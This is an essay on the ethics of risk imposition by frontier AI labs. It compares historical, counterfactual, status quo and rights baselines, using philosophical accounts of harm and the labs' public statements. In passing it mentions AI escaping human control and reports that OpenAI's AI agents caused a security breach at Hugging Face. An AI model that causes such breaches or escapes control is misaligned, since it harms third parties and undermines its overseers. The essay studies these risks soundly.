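# Which baseline decides whether building AGI imposes a risk on others

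## What it means to impose a risk, and why a baseline is needed

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work; superintelligence would far exceed them. The handful of companies that develop the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called frontier labs. Their critics accuse them of imposing a risk on humanity, because an AI that escaped human control could kill people who had no say in building it. Some defenders reply that a world without AGI is dangerous too, because people in it keep dying of diseases that AGI might cure. The two sides disagree partly about facts, such as how likely a catastrophe is, and partly about which world to compare with the one in which the labs build AGI. To decide whether an outcome leaves someone worse off or at greater risk, one compares it with another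 situation, which philosophers call a baseline.

Researchers disagree about exactly what AGI means. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as AI with at least the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects this definition, arguing that human cognition is not itself general. Whichever is right, the baseline problem arises for any AI powerful enough to endanger people who had no part in making it.

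"Risk" also has several meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five common senses, including an unwanted event that may or may not happen, the probability of that event, and its probability multiplied by its severity. Arguments about the labs mostly concern the probability. Absolute risk is the total probability of a harm, whoever contributes to it. Marginal risk is the difference that one system or developer makes to that probability, measured from a stated baseline. *Marginal Risk is BS*, a blog post hostile to the idea, describes it as how much worse one more dangerous AI system makes things, given that other people are already building them. The baseline here is that the other labs carry on. If they would all stop instead, the same lab's marginal risk could be very different.

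One party imposes a risk when it creates that risk for others who have not agreed to bear it. The mathematician Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, gives the example of a taxi that reaches a bridge just as the bridge begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. A sane passenger would decline. Häggström adds that the driver at least asks, whereas Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has asked few or none of the eight billion people whom a new model might endanger. The taxi case is easy partly because everyone knows that if the driver doesn't jump, the car waits five minutes and nobody dies. People who argue about AGI have not agreed on what the alternative to building it is.

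### One river, two verdicts

Suppose a town drinks from a river that a tannery has polluted for decades. Ten years ago, each resident had a 2 in 100 chance of falling seriously ill from the water over the following decade. Then a dye factory opened upstream, and the chance is now 4 in 100. If the factory's owner had not built it, a rival would have built a dirtier one on the same site, and the chance would now be 6 in 100.

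The residents' risk has doubled in ten years, but it is a third lower than it would have been without the factory. Both comparisons are fair and accurate. A resident and the owner could agree on every measurement of the river and still disagree about whether the factory has put the residents at greater risk, because "made worse off" has no meaning until someone specifies the baseline.

Many philosophical accounts of harm, as Immerman puts it in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, count an act as harming a person if it leaves that person worse off than in the baseline case. The choice of baseline can reverse the verdict. Immerman imagines a patient with a worsening disease whose doctor slows the decline without stopping it. The patient is worse off after the treatment than before it, but better off than without it. Hardly anyone would say that the doctor did harm, which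 suggests that comparing before and after can lead us to blame someone for a decline that had another cause.

According to Eggleston's *Some Acts Really Harm*, the philosopher Alastair Norcross accepts only statements of the form "this act is worse for her than one alternative and better than another", and gives up the unqualified claim that an act harms someone. Eggleston defends that claim. One can agree with Norcross that these comparisons exist and still think some matter more than others, and most of the dispute about AGI is over which ones do.

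One could try to avoid choosing a baseline by asking only what the factory causes. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, separates risks in roughly this way. Someone who makes toast creates a tiny chance of a fire that kills a neighbour. The neighbour already faces some risk of dying in a fire, and the toast-maker imposes only the risk of a death that the toast-making causes. In the river case, the factory likewise imposes only the risk of illness caused by its own dye, roughly 2 in 100, whether or not a rival was waiting for the site.

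Tracing causes in this way is a good method for finding out whose risk it is, but a poor one for finding out whether the people exposed are worse off. Immerman describes a passer-by who shoves a pedestrian out of the path of a car, causing the pedestrian to fall and skin a knee. The shove caused the injury, but without it the car would have hit the pedestrian, so the passer-by did no harm overall. A complete description of the river therefore needs both a causal account and a comparison, which can lead to different conclusions.

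If harm consists in being worse off than in some baseline case, then a risk of harm is a chance of being worse off than in that case. On that view, a baseline is needed even though the labs are accused of creating risk rather than harm. The distinction still matters, because Perry argues in *Risk, Harm, Interests, and Rights* that imposing a risk of physical harm is not itself a harm, though other philosophers think it is. But Perry also argues that, for moral purposes at least, ordinary facts and scientific knowledge cannot by themselves settle how large a risk one person has imposed on another.

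### The four baselines

Four candidates recur in arguments about AGI.

The **historical baseline** is the affected people's situation before the conduct began. For AGI, this means comparing the danger people face because of the labs with the danger they faced before anyone set out to build such systems. In *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, Perry (2003) argues for a historical test of harm and against the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg's counterfactual test.

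The **counterfactual baseline** is the situation people would have been in if the agent had not acted as it did. For a single lab, this is a world in which that lab does not build AGI and everyone else reacts, perhaps by slowing down or by taking over its customers and staff. The comparison is very different if all the labs are removed, because the baseline is then a world with no frontier AI.

The **status quo baseline** is people's current situation, taken either as a snapshot or as the course the world is now on. Under the first reading, AGI is compared with today's world, which already contains the labs and their models. Under the second, it is compared with the future that world is heading toward, including its diseases, its wars and whatever the labs were going to do next.

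The **rights baseline** is the position people would be in if everyone had respected others' rights and done their duty. Immerman discusses a similar baseline, the "moral minimum", in which the agent meets every obligation and does nothing more. For AGI, the rights baseline is a world in which no lab exposes others to grave danger without whatever permission it needs from them, so we have to decide what that permission is before we can apply the baseline.

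In the river example, each baseline leads to a different conclusion about the factory. For the last row, suppose that the chance of illness would be 1 in 100 if the tannery and the factory had both respected the residents' rights.

| Baseline | Residents' chance of illness in the baseline | The actual 4 in 100, by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Historical | 2 in 100, before the factory opened | higher by 2 |
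| Counterfactual | 6 in 100, with the rival on the site | lower by 2 |
| Status quo (snapshot) | 4 in 100, today | the same |
| Rights | 1 in 100, with everyone's duties done | higher by 3 |

In the status quo row, the factory adds nothing by continuing to run, because after ten years its pollution is already part of today's river. Any long-running source of danger looks harmless on that comparison. The rights row is also complicated, because the tannery accounts for one of the three extra points.

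### The argument that every option is unilateral

People use a baseline to measure a change, but they rely on a default to settle who has to justify what. A default is the option or situation that needs no special justification, while departures from it do. The factory's owner could accept the historical figures, admit that the risk has doubled, and still deny that anyone needed a special reason to change the river from how it was ten years ago.

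The distinction matters for a particular defence of building AGI. Critics say that a lab acts unilaterally, meaning that it settles a matter for other people without their agreement. The defence runs as follows:

1. Building AGI decides for everyone, including people who object to it.
2. Not building AGI also decides for everyone, including people who would have wanted it.
3. Neither option is the default.
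4. So the charge of acting unilaterally cannot count against building.

Many of the critics accept the first premise. The online essay *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* says that whoever deploys AGI has "decided to change the world for everyone", including billions of people who had no say. The essay concedes that nobody can hold a worldwide referendum before every invention. One commenter objected that the most basic version of the complaint would apply equally to industrialization. That seems right. Plenty of inventors have changed the world for people they never consulted, and most of them did nothing wrong, so the first premise gives either side only limited support.

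The nearest published support for the second and third premises comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he writes that some 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and that one could just as fairly say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, and denies that humanity is choosing between "a risk-free baseline and a risky AI venture".

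This does not establish the third premise, however. Bostrom's point is that every path has dangers, but a dangerous path can still be the default. People who live on the slope of a volcano are at risk, yet anyone who wants to move them by force still has to justify doing so. Bostrom also compares paths for humanity as a whole and asks when to launch, not what one company may do on its own authority. If one lab declines to build AGI, others may still build it.

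Without the third premise, the first two look too weak to support the conclusion. Suppose the default were a world without frontier labs. Building and not building might still each affect everyone, in line with the first two premises, yet only the builders would owe the rest of humanity an explanation. A defender of the argument could try to do without the third premise by saying that a feature two options share can never count against one of them. But if being unilateral counts against an option only when that option departs from a default, building and not building don't share the feature that matters.

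### Whether, who and wrongly

People who argue about the labs often fail to distinguish whether a risk is imposed, who imposes it, and whether imposing it is wrong. In the river example, whether a risk is imposed depends on a comparison and on what the residents have agreed to. Who imposes it also depends on causes, since the tannery and the factory each pollute the water. Answering both questions would not settle whether imposing the risk is wrong, because an imposed risk can be justified.

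Smith describes a terminology in which infringing a right means acting against it, and violating a right means infringing it without sufficient justification. Someone who suddenly falls ill and takes a life-saving drug from another person's stock, with no time to ask, infringes the owner's right but plausibly does not violate it. Immerman similarly distinguishes harming from failing in a duty. A parent who throws a rock at a dog to stop it attacking a toddler harms the dog but does what a parent should.

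The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry holds that each person has a prima facie right, one that other considerations can override, not to be exposed to risk through the actions of others. If the right were absolute, nobody could drive a car through a town. It is hard to say when the right is overridden, and the size of the risk cannot be the whole answer. Smith imagines someone who picks one revolver at random out of 100,000, only one of which holds a bullet, spins the cylinder and fires at a sleeping stranger. With six chambers to a revolver, the chance of death is 1 in 600,000, yet the act is plainly wrong. Making toast also exposes a neighbour to a tiny risk, but nobody may use force to stop it.

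The charge of acting unilaterally belongs to the third question because it concerns who made the decision. A lab that proved its marginal risk to be small would not have fully answered it. But a lab can't be required to get every person's consent either. Häggström accepts that this would give everyone a veto over any project that affects many people, and would halt technological progress. Häggström asks instead for democratically legitimate collective consent, and finds none at present.

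A risk can also be justified by exchange. Drivers may endanger other people in a town partly because those people are allowed to drive too, and the Stanford entry extends the idea to any fair system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. Hardly anyone outside the labs can expose the labs' staff to a comparable danger in return, so a lab using this defence would have to point to AGI's benefits to the people at risk. The size of those benefits again depends on which world is used as the baseline.

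## The historical baseline: people's situation before the labs began

The most natural way to tell whether someone has been harmed is to compare their situation now with their situation before. A broken leg is a harm because the leg used to be whole. Applied to AGI, this comparison seems to favour the critics, since nobody faced any danger from frontier labs before the labs existed. But a baseline that works for a broken leg may not work for a chance of extinction, and it runs into problems even in some cases of ordinary injury.

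### Feinberg's test and Perry's reply

Feinberg held that A harms B only if A acts, the act is at least negligent towards B, A has no excuse or justification, and the act adversely affects B's interests and violates B's rights. Perry drops the conditions about fault, justification and rights. Someone who accidentally burns down a neighbour's house has harmed the neighbour, whether or not they are to blame. A critic who follows Perry can therefore say that a lab did harm without proving that it was negligent.

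That leaves the adverse effect, for which Feinberg distinguished two tests. The worsening test uses the historical baseline and the counterfactual test uses the counterfactual baseline, so their results can differ, as they did for the river. Feinberg chose the counterfactual test.

Perry argues against that choice with a 1927 Wisconsin case, *Kingston v. Chicago and Northwestern Railway*. Two fires with separate origins joined and burned down the plaintiff's house, which either fire alone would have destroyed. On the counterfactual test, a person who started one fire did the owner no harm, because the other fire would have burned the house anyway. If two people had started the two fires, the test would imply that neither had harmed the owner, even though their fires destroyed the house.

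Feinberg had a reply to some cases like this. A taxi driver negligently hits another car on the way to the airport. The passenger breaks a leg and misses the flight, and the plane crashes soon after take-off, killing everyone aboard. The passenger would have died if the driver had been careful, so by the counterfactual test the driver seems not to have harmed them. Feinberg admitted that this conflicts with common sense. He answered that between the collision and the plane crash, the passenger was worse off than they would have been with careful driving. He thought that was enough for harm, and that the period ended early only because of a fluke.

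Perry sees no reason to limit the comparison to that period. The counterfactual test covers everything that would have happened, so by that test a passenger with a broken leg was already better off than one on the way to a fatal flight. Perry also changes the fire case to remove that period. One fire destroys the house and burns the fuel in a second fire's path. Without the first fire, the second would have reached the house at exactly the same moment. The owner is never worse off than they would otherwise have been, yet Perry thinks it indisputable that the first fire did harm.

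In *Harm*, Rabenberg (2015) describes a case in which Jim breaks someone's arm. Had Jim not done so, Joe would have torn the arm off at the same time. The victim may be glad that it was Jim who acted, but Rabenberg still finds it absurd to deny that the broken arm is a harm.

Under the counterfactual test, some acts that seem harmless also count as harmful. *A Hybrid Account of Harm* (Unruh, 2022) repeats a case in which Batman plans to give Robin some golf clubs, but tries them out and decides to keep them. Robin is worse off than if Batman had never tried the clubs, but hardly anyone would say that missing out on a present harmed him.

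One of Feinberg's cases seems to count against the historical baseline. Someone abducts a model just before the Miss America pageant, which she would have won, along with a million dollars. Feinberg thought the abduction harmed her even though it left her no worse off than before. Perry replies that it did leave her worse off, because she had the option of entering the pageant before the abduction and then lost it. This reply also covers a variant in which a second gang would have abducted her if the first had not. The counterfactual test implies that she was not harmed in that variant, though Feinberg thought she obviously was.

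Perry concludes that a person suffers harm only if something causes one of their relevant interests to deteriorate over time. This condition is not sufficient, since some setbacks may be too slight or of the wrong kind to count as harm.

### Harm and compensation

Courts return to the counterfactual comparison when they work out damages. Suppose someone wrongfully burns down a house moments before a fire started by lightning would have destroyed it. Courts have generally awarded the owner nothing, or only the value of those few moments. They follow the rule Lord Blackburn stated in the Rawyards case of 1880, that damages should put injured people, as nearly as money can, in the position they would have been in without the wrong.

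Perry accepts the rule as a first approximation, distinguishing the harm the owner suffered from the damages the wrongdoer should now pay. Money cannot undo the past, so a court may reasonably consider what Perry calls "net-worseoffness", how much worse off the owner is now than they would have been without the wrong. Perry admits to being dissatisfied with this justification.

Whether someone ends up worse off overall is also only one consideration among several. The *Kingston* court said that the defendant would owe nothing if the other fire had started naturally, but the full amount if another wrongdoer had set it. Perry thinks the taxi driver should pay for the passenger's leg injury, because the passenger's escape was a coincidence with little connection to anything the driver did, but concedes that one could make a respectable argument for the opposite result.

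A lab that says someone else would have built AGI anyway is offering a counterfactual defence. If Perry is right, that defence affects how much compensation a wrongdoer owes, but it doesn't show that the lab did no harm. On Perry's view, the defence is also weaker when the other cause is another wrongdoer than when it is a natural event such as lightning. And a rule about compensation would be of little use after human extinction, because nobody would be left to compensate.

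### Adding a cause

The historical account has had few supporters, and even Zhou, who defends it in *What it means to suffer harm*, calls it the "most unpopular" account of harm. One reason is that in its simplest form it implies that the wrong people have caused harm, such as the doctor in Immerman's example who slows a disease without stopping it.

*What it means for an event to harm* (Zhou 2024) avoids this result by holding that an event harms a person if and only if it causes that person to be worse off than before. On this account, the doctor did no harm, because the disease made the patient worse, not the treatment. Unruh handles a similar case by distinguishing between suffering harm and being harmed by someone else. The patient does suffer harm, but that doesn't settle whether the doctor harmed them.

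The repair depends on what counts as a cause. If a fire causes a loss only when the loss would not have happened without it, neither fire in *Kingston* caused the loss, and the historical account fails on the same case as Feinberg's. Zhou takes no position on the correct theory of causation but assumes that this simple one is false. Perry prefers a test devised by the legal scholar Richard Wright, under which a cause is a necessary member of some set of conditions that together suffice for the effect. One of the fires, together with the wind and the dry timber, is enough to burn down the house without the other fire, but the wind and timber alone are not. The same is true of the other fire, so both are causes.

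Even with causation added, the account implies that a passer-by who shoves a pedestrian out of a car's path does harm, because the shove causes a skinned knee. Immerman counts this against the account, but he is asking about harm all things considered, whereas Zhou is defining harm in some respect, which philosophers call pro tanto harm. A skinned knee is surely a harm in that sense, even if the shove also saved the pedestrian's life.

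Perry takes a similar view of a rescuer who has to break a person's arm to save their life. People have many separate interests, and Perry sees no good reason to think that these all reduce to a single interest, in which saving the life could cancel out the broken arm. The rescue may justify the injury, but the person has still been injured. Someone who defends AGI by pointing to future cures is at best in the rescuer's position. The cures might justify putting people in danger, but they would not show that building AGI put no one in danger.

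### The argument against the labs

With causation included, the historical argument about AGI runs as follows:

1. Before the labs began, people faced no danger from attempts to build AGI.
2. They face such a danger now.
3. The labs' work is a cause of the change.
4. Most of the people in danger never agreed to bear it.
5. So the labs impose a risk on them.

None of these steps depends on what anyone else would have done.

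*AGI deployment as an act of aggression* (2023) makes an argument of this kind. It accepts people risking their own lives for a chance at a fortune, but objects when they also risk the lives of others, including people who have never heard of AI. Economists call a cost that an enterprise imposes on outsiders a negative externality, and the essay applies the term even to costs that may never arise.

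The author also denies that a share of the winnings would put things right. If someone drugged a short-sighted stranger in an alley and performed laser eye surgery, the stranger would have a complaint even if the operation went well. This example fits the historical test less well than the bet does, because the stranger now sees better than before. For the author, the harm is the loss of the ability to choose. Perry makes a similar point about the abducted contestant, who had an option before the crime but not after it.

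The argument also has to extend from harm to risk, which Perry does not count as a harm in itself. People have a basic interest in not being injured. Their interest in not being endangered by others derives from it, and is worth protecting mainly because doing so makes injuries less likely. If the injury never happens and nobody suffers fright or indignity, Perry finds no harm. On this view the labs have not harmed anyone merely by raising the chance of a catastrophe. But Perry also holds that people can have a right against conduct that might harm them, and such a right is enough for the critics' argument.

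Zhou (2024), in *Undesirably risky affairs*, defends the less popular view that exposure to an unwanted risk can itself harm people. If so, the historical test applies directly to AGI. A drawback is that harm then depends partly on people's desires. Someone who welcomes AGI, including its dangers, would seem to suffer no such harm, and it is unclear whether a farmer who has never heard of AGI does.

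### Which date?

Fritzsche and Unruh (2026), in *The Concept of Harm in Medical Ethics*, point out that a historical account of harm is incomplete until someone chooses which earlier time to compare with. They imagine a man on life support after a major stroke, who will survive with permanent impairments. His partner compares his condition with how he was before the stroke, so she regards further treatment as possibly harmful. If she had compared it with how he was when he arrived at the hospital, she might have viewed the treatment more favorably.

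The choice of baseline date is just as open for AGI. DeepMind was founded in 2010, OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. A company founded in 2021 could set the baseline at the day before its founding. Others had been pursuing AGI for a decade by then, so the company could say that most of the danger already existed. Some safety policies use an even later baseline, comparing new models with those from 2023.

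By definition, the historical baseline must be a date before the conduct in question began. If the complaint is against the labs together, the date must be earlier than all of them. If the complaint is against one lab, the date can be the day before that lab opened, but everything the lab has caused since then counts. Because Zhou requires causation, very early dates are also less misleading. Most people today have better prospects than people had in 1900, but that does not excuse a danger a company has created since.

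Applying the test to risk raises a harder problem because a risk concerns the future, unlike the question of whether a house stood last year. Even in 2009 there was some chance that people would found companies, build AGI and lose control of it. If that chance belongs in the baseline, people in 2009 already faced the danger, and the first step of the argument is false.

The critics can answer that the baseline should leave out any danger that depended on the choices being judged. A house next door to an arsonist may be likely to burn for years before he sets fire to it, but he is still the source of that risk. This answer seems right, but it makes the baseline a counterfactual rather than a plain record of the past. To leave out what the labs were going to do, we have to ask what people's prospects would have been otherwise.

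### Cures that never arrive

Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence to surgery for a fatal condition depends on the fact that people were already ageing and falling ill before the labs began. Under the causal version of the historical test, the harm from old age does not count against the labs, because they did not cause it.

The historical baseline is less helpful for measuring what AGI might do for the sick. If AGI halted a patient's disease without reversing it, the patient would be no better off than before, so a purely historical comparison would show no benefit. Yet the doctor in Immerman's example plainly benefits the patient just by slowing the decline. The historical baseline may therefore help identify who has suffered a loss, but be a poor measure of how much good a treatment does, which is what defenders of AGI care about most in the comparison.

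They can go further and say that deciding not to build AGI would harm the people it might have cured. Perry would call this a failure to benefit them. Perry takes the same view of a negligent doctor who improves a patient's condition by less than she should have. She may have to answer for neglecting her duty, but she did not make the patient's condition worse.

Perry is less confident about two other cases. In one, someone does something to a woman's body before she conceives that causes her child to develop only one arm. In the other, someone prevents a sick person from recovering. Both look like harm, although neither victim was previously better off in the relevant way. Perry suggests, very tentatively, that each victim had a natural potential, to grow two arms or to heal, and that interfering with it counts as a worsening. Perry calls this slippery ground, because almost any missed benefit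 could be described as a lost potential. The potential must therefore belong to the nature of the person affected. Bodies do not recover from old age by themselves, so by this standard a lab that declines to build AGI does not interfere with any such potential.

According to Rabenberg, Matthew Hanser counts losing a basic good, such as sight, as a harm, and being prevented from gaining one as a derivative harm. Someone who accepted Hanser's account could say that a ban on AGI harmed patients by keeping a cure from them. Unruh is closer to Perry, and observes that losses generally give people a claim to compensation while missed benefits do not. But Unruh adds that people also suffer harm simply by being badly off, whatever their past, because otherwise a child born with a painful condition would suffer no harm. On this view, the sick suffer harm and have not merely missed a benefit, but it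 doesn't follow that a lab harmed them by failing to look for a cure.

The nearest parallel to a lab that abandons AGI may be another of Perry's examples, in which the head of the pageant cancels it for sound financial reasons and a woman who hoped to enter loses that option. Perry, who calls the point speculative, doubts that this harms her, at least in the way that being kept out of a pageant that went ahead would have. If Perry is right, a lab that abandons AGI leaves people without something they never had, whereas building it exposes them to a new danger. This gives the critics a reason to treat not building as the default, though a defender can reply that missing a cure may matter as much to a dying patient as losing something they already had.

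### The industrialization objection

The commenter who compared AGI with industrialization meant the point to apply to any technology that changes the world. Factories exposed their neighbours to smoke they had not breathed before, and the owners did not ask for their consent. The commenter nonetheless regards technological progress as one of the main reasons human life has improved, and values a society where people are free to build and sell technologies as long as they obey the law.

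The historical test implies that industrialists imposed risks on other people, and they did. Boilers exploded and smoke damaged the lungs of people who had never agreed to either. The objection would refute the test only if the test also implied that industrialization was wrong, and it doesn't, because an imposed risk can be justified. But the objection does show that creating a new danger is too common to make the labs' conduct exceptional, so the critics have to explain why AGI is worse than a factory.

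Unlike people who suffered from factory smoke, people killed by an AGI could not later pass laws against it. The commenter sets aside the problem of keeping AI under control, but still finds two differences between AI and industrialization. The first is military. A country that refused to industrialize could not compete with its rivals, and the same may be true of a country that keeps AI out of its army and police. But AI may be unfit for those jobs, for instance because an automated army would make a coup too easy. In that case, other countries have good reason not to adopt it, and anyone who builds it anyway gains an advantage that those countries cannot safely counter.

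The second difference is speed. Older technologies took decades or centuries to develop, so a 10% slowdown could have delayed their benefits by a lifetime. With AI, the commenter argues, going faster brings the benefits forward by only years or even months, while laws and institutions struggle to keep up. The argument is only about modest delays. Small improvements in governance could easily make up for a six-month wait, but the commenter thinks that only the prospect of catastrophic or irreversible harm could justify a ten-year one.

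The essayist replied that AGI differs in another way from earlier tools, which made people more powerful but left them dependent on one another. Even an army with modern guns needs soldiers who trust their leaders, and those soldiers might mutiny. An army of obedient AGIs could not mutiny, and whoever controlled it would need nobody else's agreement.

Another participant was inclined to accept the comparison between AGI and industrialization, and to conclude that slower technological change would have been better in the past too. Progress has improved people's lives partly by luck, since no invention happened to let a small group destroy the world. This participant asked why a general slowdown would not be worthwhile if it cut the risk of an existential catastrophe from 20% to 10%, or to 1%. On this view, the labs cannot defend their work by comparing it to industrialization.

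## The counterfactual baseline: what would happen if one lab did not build

When critics accuse a lab of endangering people, its defenders often reply that someone else would build AGI anyway. This reply is strong if harm depends on what would otherwise have happened, which Immerman says is currently the most popular account of harm among philosophers. It is irrelevant under the historical test, which depends only on whether people became worse off and what made them so.

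### What the account says

On the counterfactual comparative account, an act harms a person if and only if that person would have been better off had the agent not done it. Hanna (2016), in *Harm: Omission, Preemption, Freedom*, states the account for events in general, including earthquakes. An event is harmful overall for someone if and only if that person is better off in the closest possible world where the event doesn't occur than they are as a result of the event. A possible world is a complete way that things could have gone, and the closest is the one most like ours apart from the missing event. To judge whether a burglary harmed a family, we imagine that the burglar stayed at home, not that the burglar came round with a gift, although that was also possible.

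Let R be a person's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe if a lab builds AGI, and R* their chance if the lab does not. On the counterfactual account, the lab adds R − R* to that person's risk. If the difference is zero or negative, the lab imposes no risk overall, however dangerous its models are.

Immerman points out that medical researchers already think this way. They test a treatment by comparing patients who received it with patients who did not, rather than comparing patients before and after, which separates the effects of the treatment from those of the disease. The account also easily handles a kind of case that troubled Perry. Northcott (2015), in *Harm and Causation*, imagines someone who prevents a surgeon from curing a patient's blindness. The patient is as blind as before but would otherwise have been able to see, so the account counts this as a harm without appealing to natural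 potentials.

### Presents that never arrive

Klocksiem (2012), in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*, answers five objections to the account. One is that it blurs the line between harming people and merely failing to benefit them. In Klocksiem's example, Archie buys a hat for Jughead and then decides to keep it. We tend to regard an intervention that stops someone from becoming better off as a harm. If the person would become better off only through an intervention, we tend to regard doing nothing as a failure to benefit. Klocksiem thinks Archie was probably never going to part with the hat, so his change of mind made no difference to Jughead.

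Hanna replies that this depends on why Archie changed his mind. If he was selfish, Klocksiem may be right. But suppose a fashion critic mocked the hat and Archie began to worry that Jughead would dislike it. Then the closest world in which Archie doesn't change his mind may be one in which he ignores the critic and hands over the hat. If so, the account implies that he harmed Jughead.

Hanna accepts that result and that Batman harms Robin a little. In the version Hanna discusses, the Joker talks Batman out of giving Robin the gift. If the Joker harms Robin by preventing the gift, Batman also harms Robin by changing his mind, because both acts affect Robin in the same way. Hanna suspects that people resist this conclusion because they are more willing to call an act harmful when they think it is wrong, and Batman did nothing wrong.

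The same reasoning applies to a lab that decides not to build AGI. On this account, the decision harms a sick person only if that person would have been better off if the lab had built it. If rivals would produce the same cures at about the same time, the sick person loses little or nothing. So a lab can't easily claim both that its work adds no danger, because others would do it anyway, and that its withdrawal would deprive the sick of a cure. To claim both, it would have to argue that its rivals would bring the dangers of AGI without the medicine, or would bring the medicine much later.

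### Harm overall and harm in one respect

Another objection, which Perry raised with the two fires, is that the account seems to imply that an event does no harm if something equally bad was about to happen anyway. In a version that Hanna takes from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack just before a flaming cannonball would have killed him.

Klocksiem and Hanna answer that the heart attack is harmful in one respect, like the rescued pedestrian's skinned knee, even if it isn't harmful overall. Hanna adds that such harms still matter. For instance, the invasiveness of life-saving surgery gives doctors a reason to look for a gentler operation that works as well. Bradley concedes that this has some merit. If Batman had known he would die either way, he would hardly have cared which of the two killed him.

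A defender of the labs can use the same distinction. A careful lab might lower everyone's total risk by displacing a reckless one, but also create a danger of its own, such as its model escaping human control. The lab would then impose no risk overall, but it would still have reason to make its model safer, and to stop building if there were a safer way to get the same protection.

The distinction does not help with a case from Norcross that Hanna and Immerman both discuss. Bobby Knight, a man with a violent temper, chokes a philosopher called Phil over a supposed slight. Knight has held back because of an anger management course, and would otherwise have dismembered Phil. The account implies that the choking benefited Phil overall. Bradley objects that people could then turn their violent acts into benefits just by becoming people who would otherwise do much worse.

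Hanna's solution is to treat free acts differently from other events. On this view, a free act is harmful overall if the victim would have been better off had the agent not freely done anything of that type, and the agent's most basic intention determines the type. Knight's most basic intention was to hurt Phil, and choking and dismembering him are two ways of doing that. Hanna therefore compares the choking with a world in which Knight doesn't try to hurt Phil at all. If Knight had lost control and could prevent the dismemberment only by choking Phil, Hanna would accept that the choking was a benefit.

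Under this revision, a lab can't excuse a dangerous model by saying that it would otherwise have released a more dangerous one. But Hanna leaves other people's free acts in the baseline, so the lab can still cite its rivals' plans.

Immerman concludes more broadly from Knight that a good baseline replaces the act with something neutral. Dismemberment is so bad that an act can be far better and still be terrible. He prefers what he calls the "worse than nothing" account, on which someone harms you if they leave you worse off than if they had done nothing to you. This rules out reckless building as the baseline for a lab, but we still have to work out what everyone else would do if the lab did nothing.

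### "If powerful AI is coming regardless"

The labs' defenders answer that the others would carry on. Their argument can take this form:

1. Other developers will build powerful AI whether or not this lab does.
2. This lab is at least as careful as the developers who would take its place.
3. The lab's presence does not speed the others up enough to cancel the benefit of its care.
4. So people's risk is no higher if the lab builds than if it does not.
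5. So the lab imposes no risk on them overall.

The step from 4 to 5 relies on the counterfactual account. Someone who holds Perry's view could accept the first four lines and reject the fifth.

Anthropic has come closest to making this argument in public, though its early version had a different emphasis. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argued that some serious safety problems might appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models, so a lab that wants to do useful safety research has to work at the frontier. The company expected rapid progress to continue and wrote that it had to prepare for "the outcomes we anticipate and not the ones we hope for", though it said progress might also slow or halt. It also recognised the danger in the third premise and promised to make every effort to avoid safety research that speeds up the deployment of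 dangerous technologies.

The first premise appears openly in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a later document that describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its AI model, Claude. The document admits that it looks peculiar for a company to build a technology it considers potentially among the most dangerous in history, and calls this "a calculated bet". It argues that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave the frontier to developers who care less about safety.

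The word "if" matters because the sentence describes what would be best assuming AI is coming, without giving evidence that it is. Calling the strategy a bet also means accepting that it could fail, and those harmed would include billions of people who did not make the bet. Askell and colleagues say elsewhere that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. They add that the company takes full responsibility for its actions regardless, so they do not use the counterfactual argument to blame competitors.

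In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, argues that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". That might be true if every lab in the democratic world stopped, but if Anthropic alone stopped, the most immediate beneficiaries would presumably include OpenAI and Google.

OpenAI makes a related but weaker claim. In June 2026 it called for an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown when one is needed, partly because the incentives of commercial and national competition are "hard to escape". Those incentives may explain why a company keeps building, but they don't show that people are safer as a result. One company can also stop for a while. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said that OpenAI had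 to pause its own model training after its AI agents caused a security breach at Hugging Face.

### Four ways for a lab not to build

"If the lab did not build" describes many possible worlds. Northcott argues that a statement about harm always means that doing one thing rather than another caused one outcome rather than another, even if the speaker doesn't mention the alternatives. Once the alternatives are clear, whether someone was harmed is as objective as any other question about what would have happened.

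Anthropic's leaders have discussed at least four counterfactuals. In the first, one lab stops and the rest carry on. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, argues that this would achieve much less than a coordinated pause, because it would only change which company is in front.

In the second, the lab stops and also argues publicly for a general halt. Under a plan of this kind in *Core views*, Anthropic would "sound the alarm" if safety proved essentially unsolvable, so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI. A milder version has already happened. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company has put off pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model until at least January 2027, while calling for new rules.

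Third, all the labs might stop. Anthropic thinks an effective slowdown would probably be good, and expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

The last baseline is a world in which the lab never existed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, uses this baseline to explain why he helped to found Anthropic. He argues that the company could make the overall risk lower than it would be "if we didn't exist" by showing that careful practices are possible and pushing competitors to copy them. Amodei admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also accelerates the field.

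These contrasts can differ widely, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose several labs are building AGI, including a fairly careful one called Lab A, and everyone has a 10 in 100 chance of dying in an AI catastrophe over the next 20 years.

- If Lab A stops quietly, its staff and customers move to less careful rivals, and the chance rises to 11 in 100.
- If Lab A stops and campaigns for a halt, there is a 30% chance that governments stop every lab. A halt would leave a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe, because someone might build AGI in secret. If the campaign fails, the chance is 11 in 100, as before. The overall chance is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 11 = 8 in 100.
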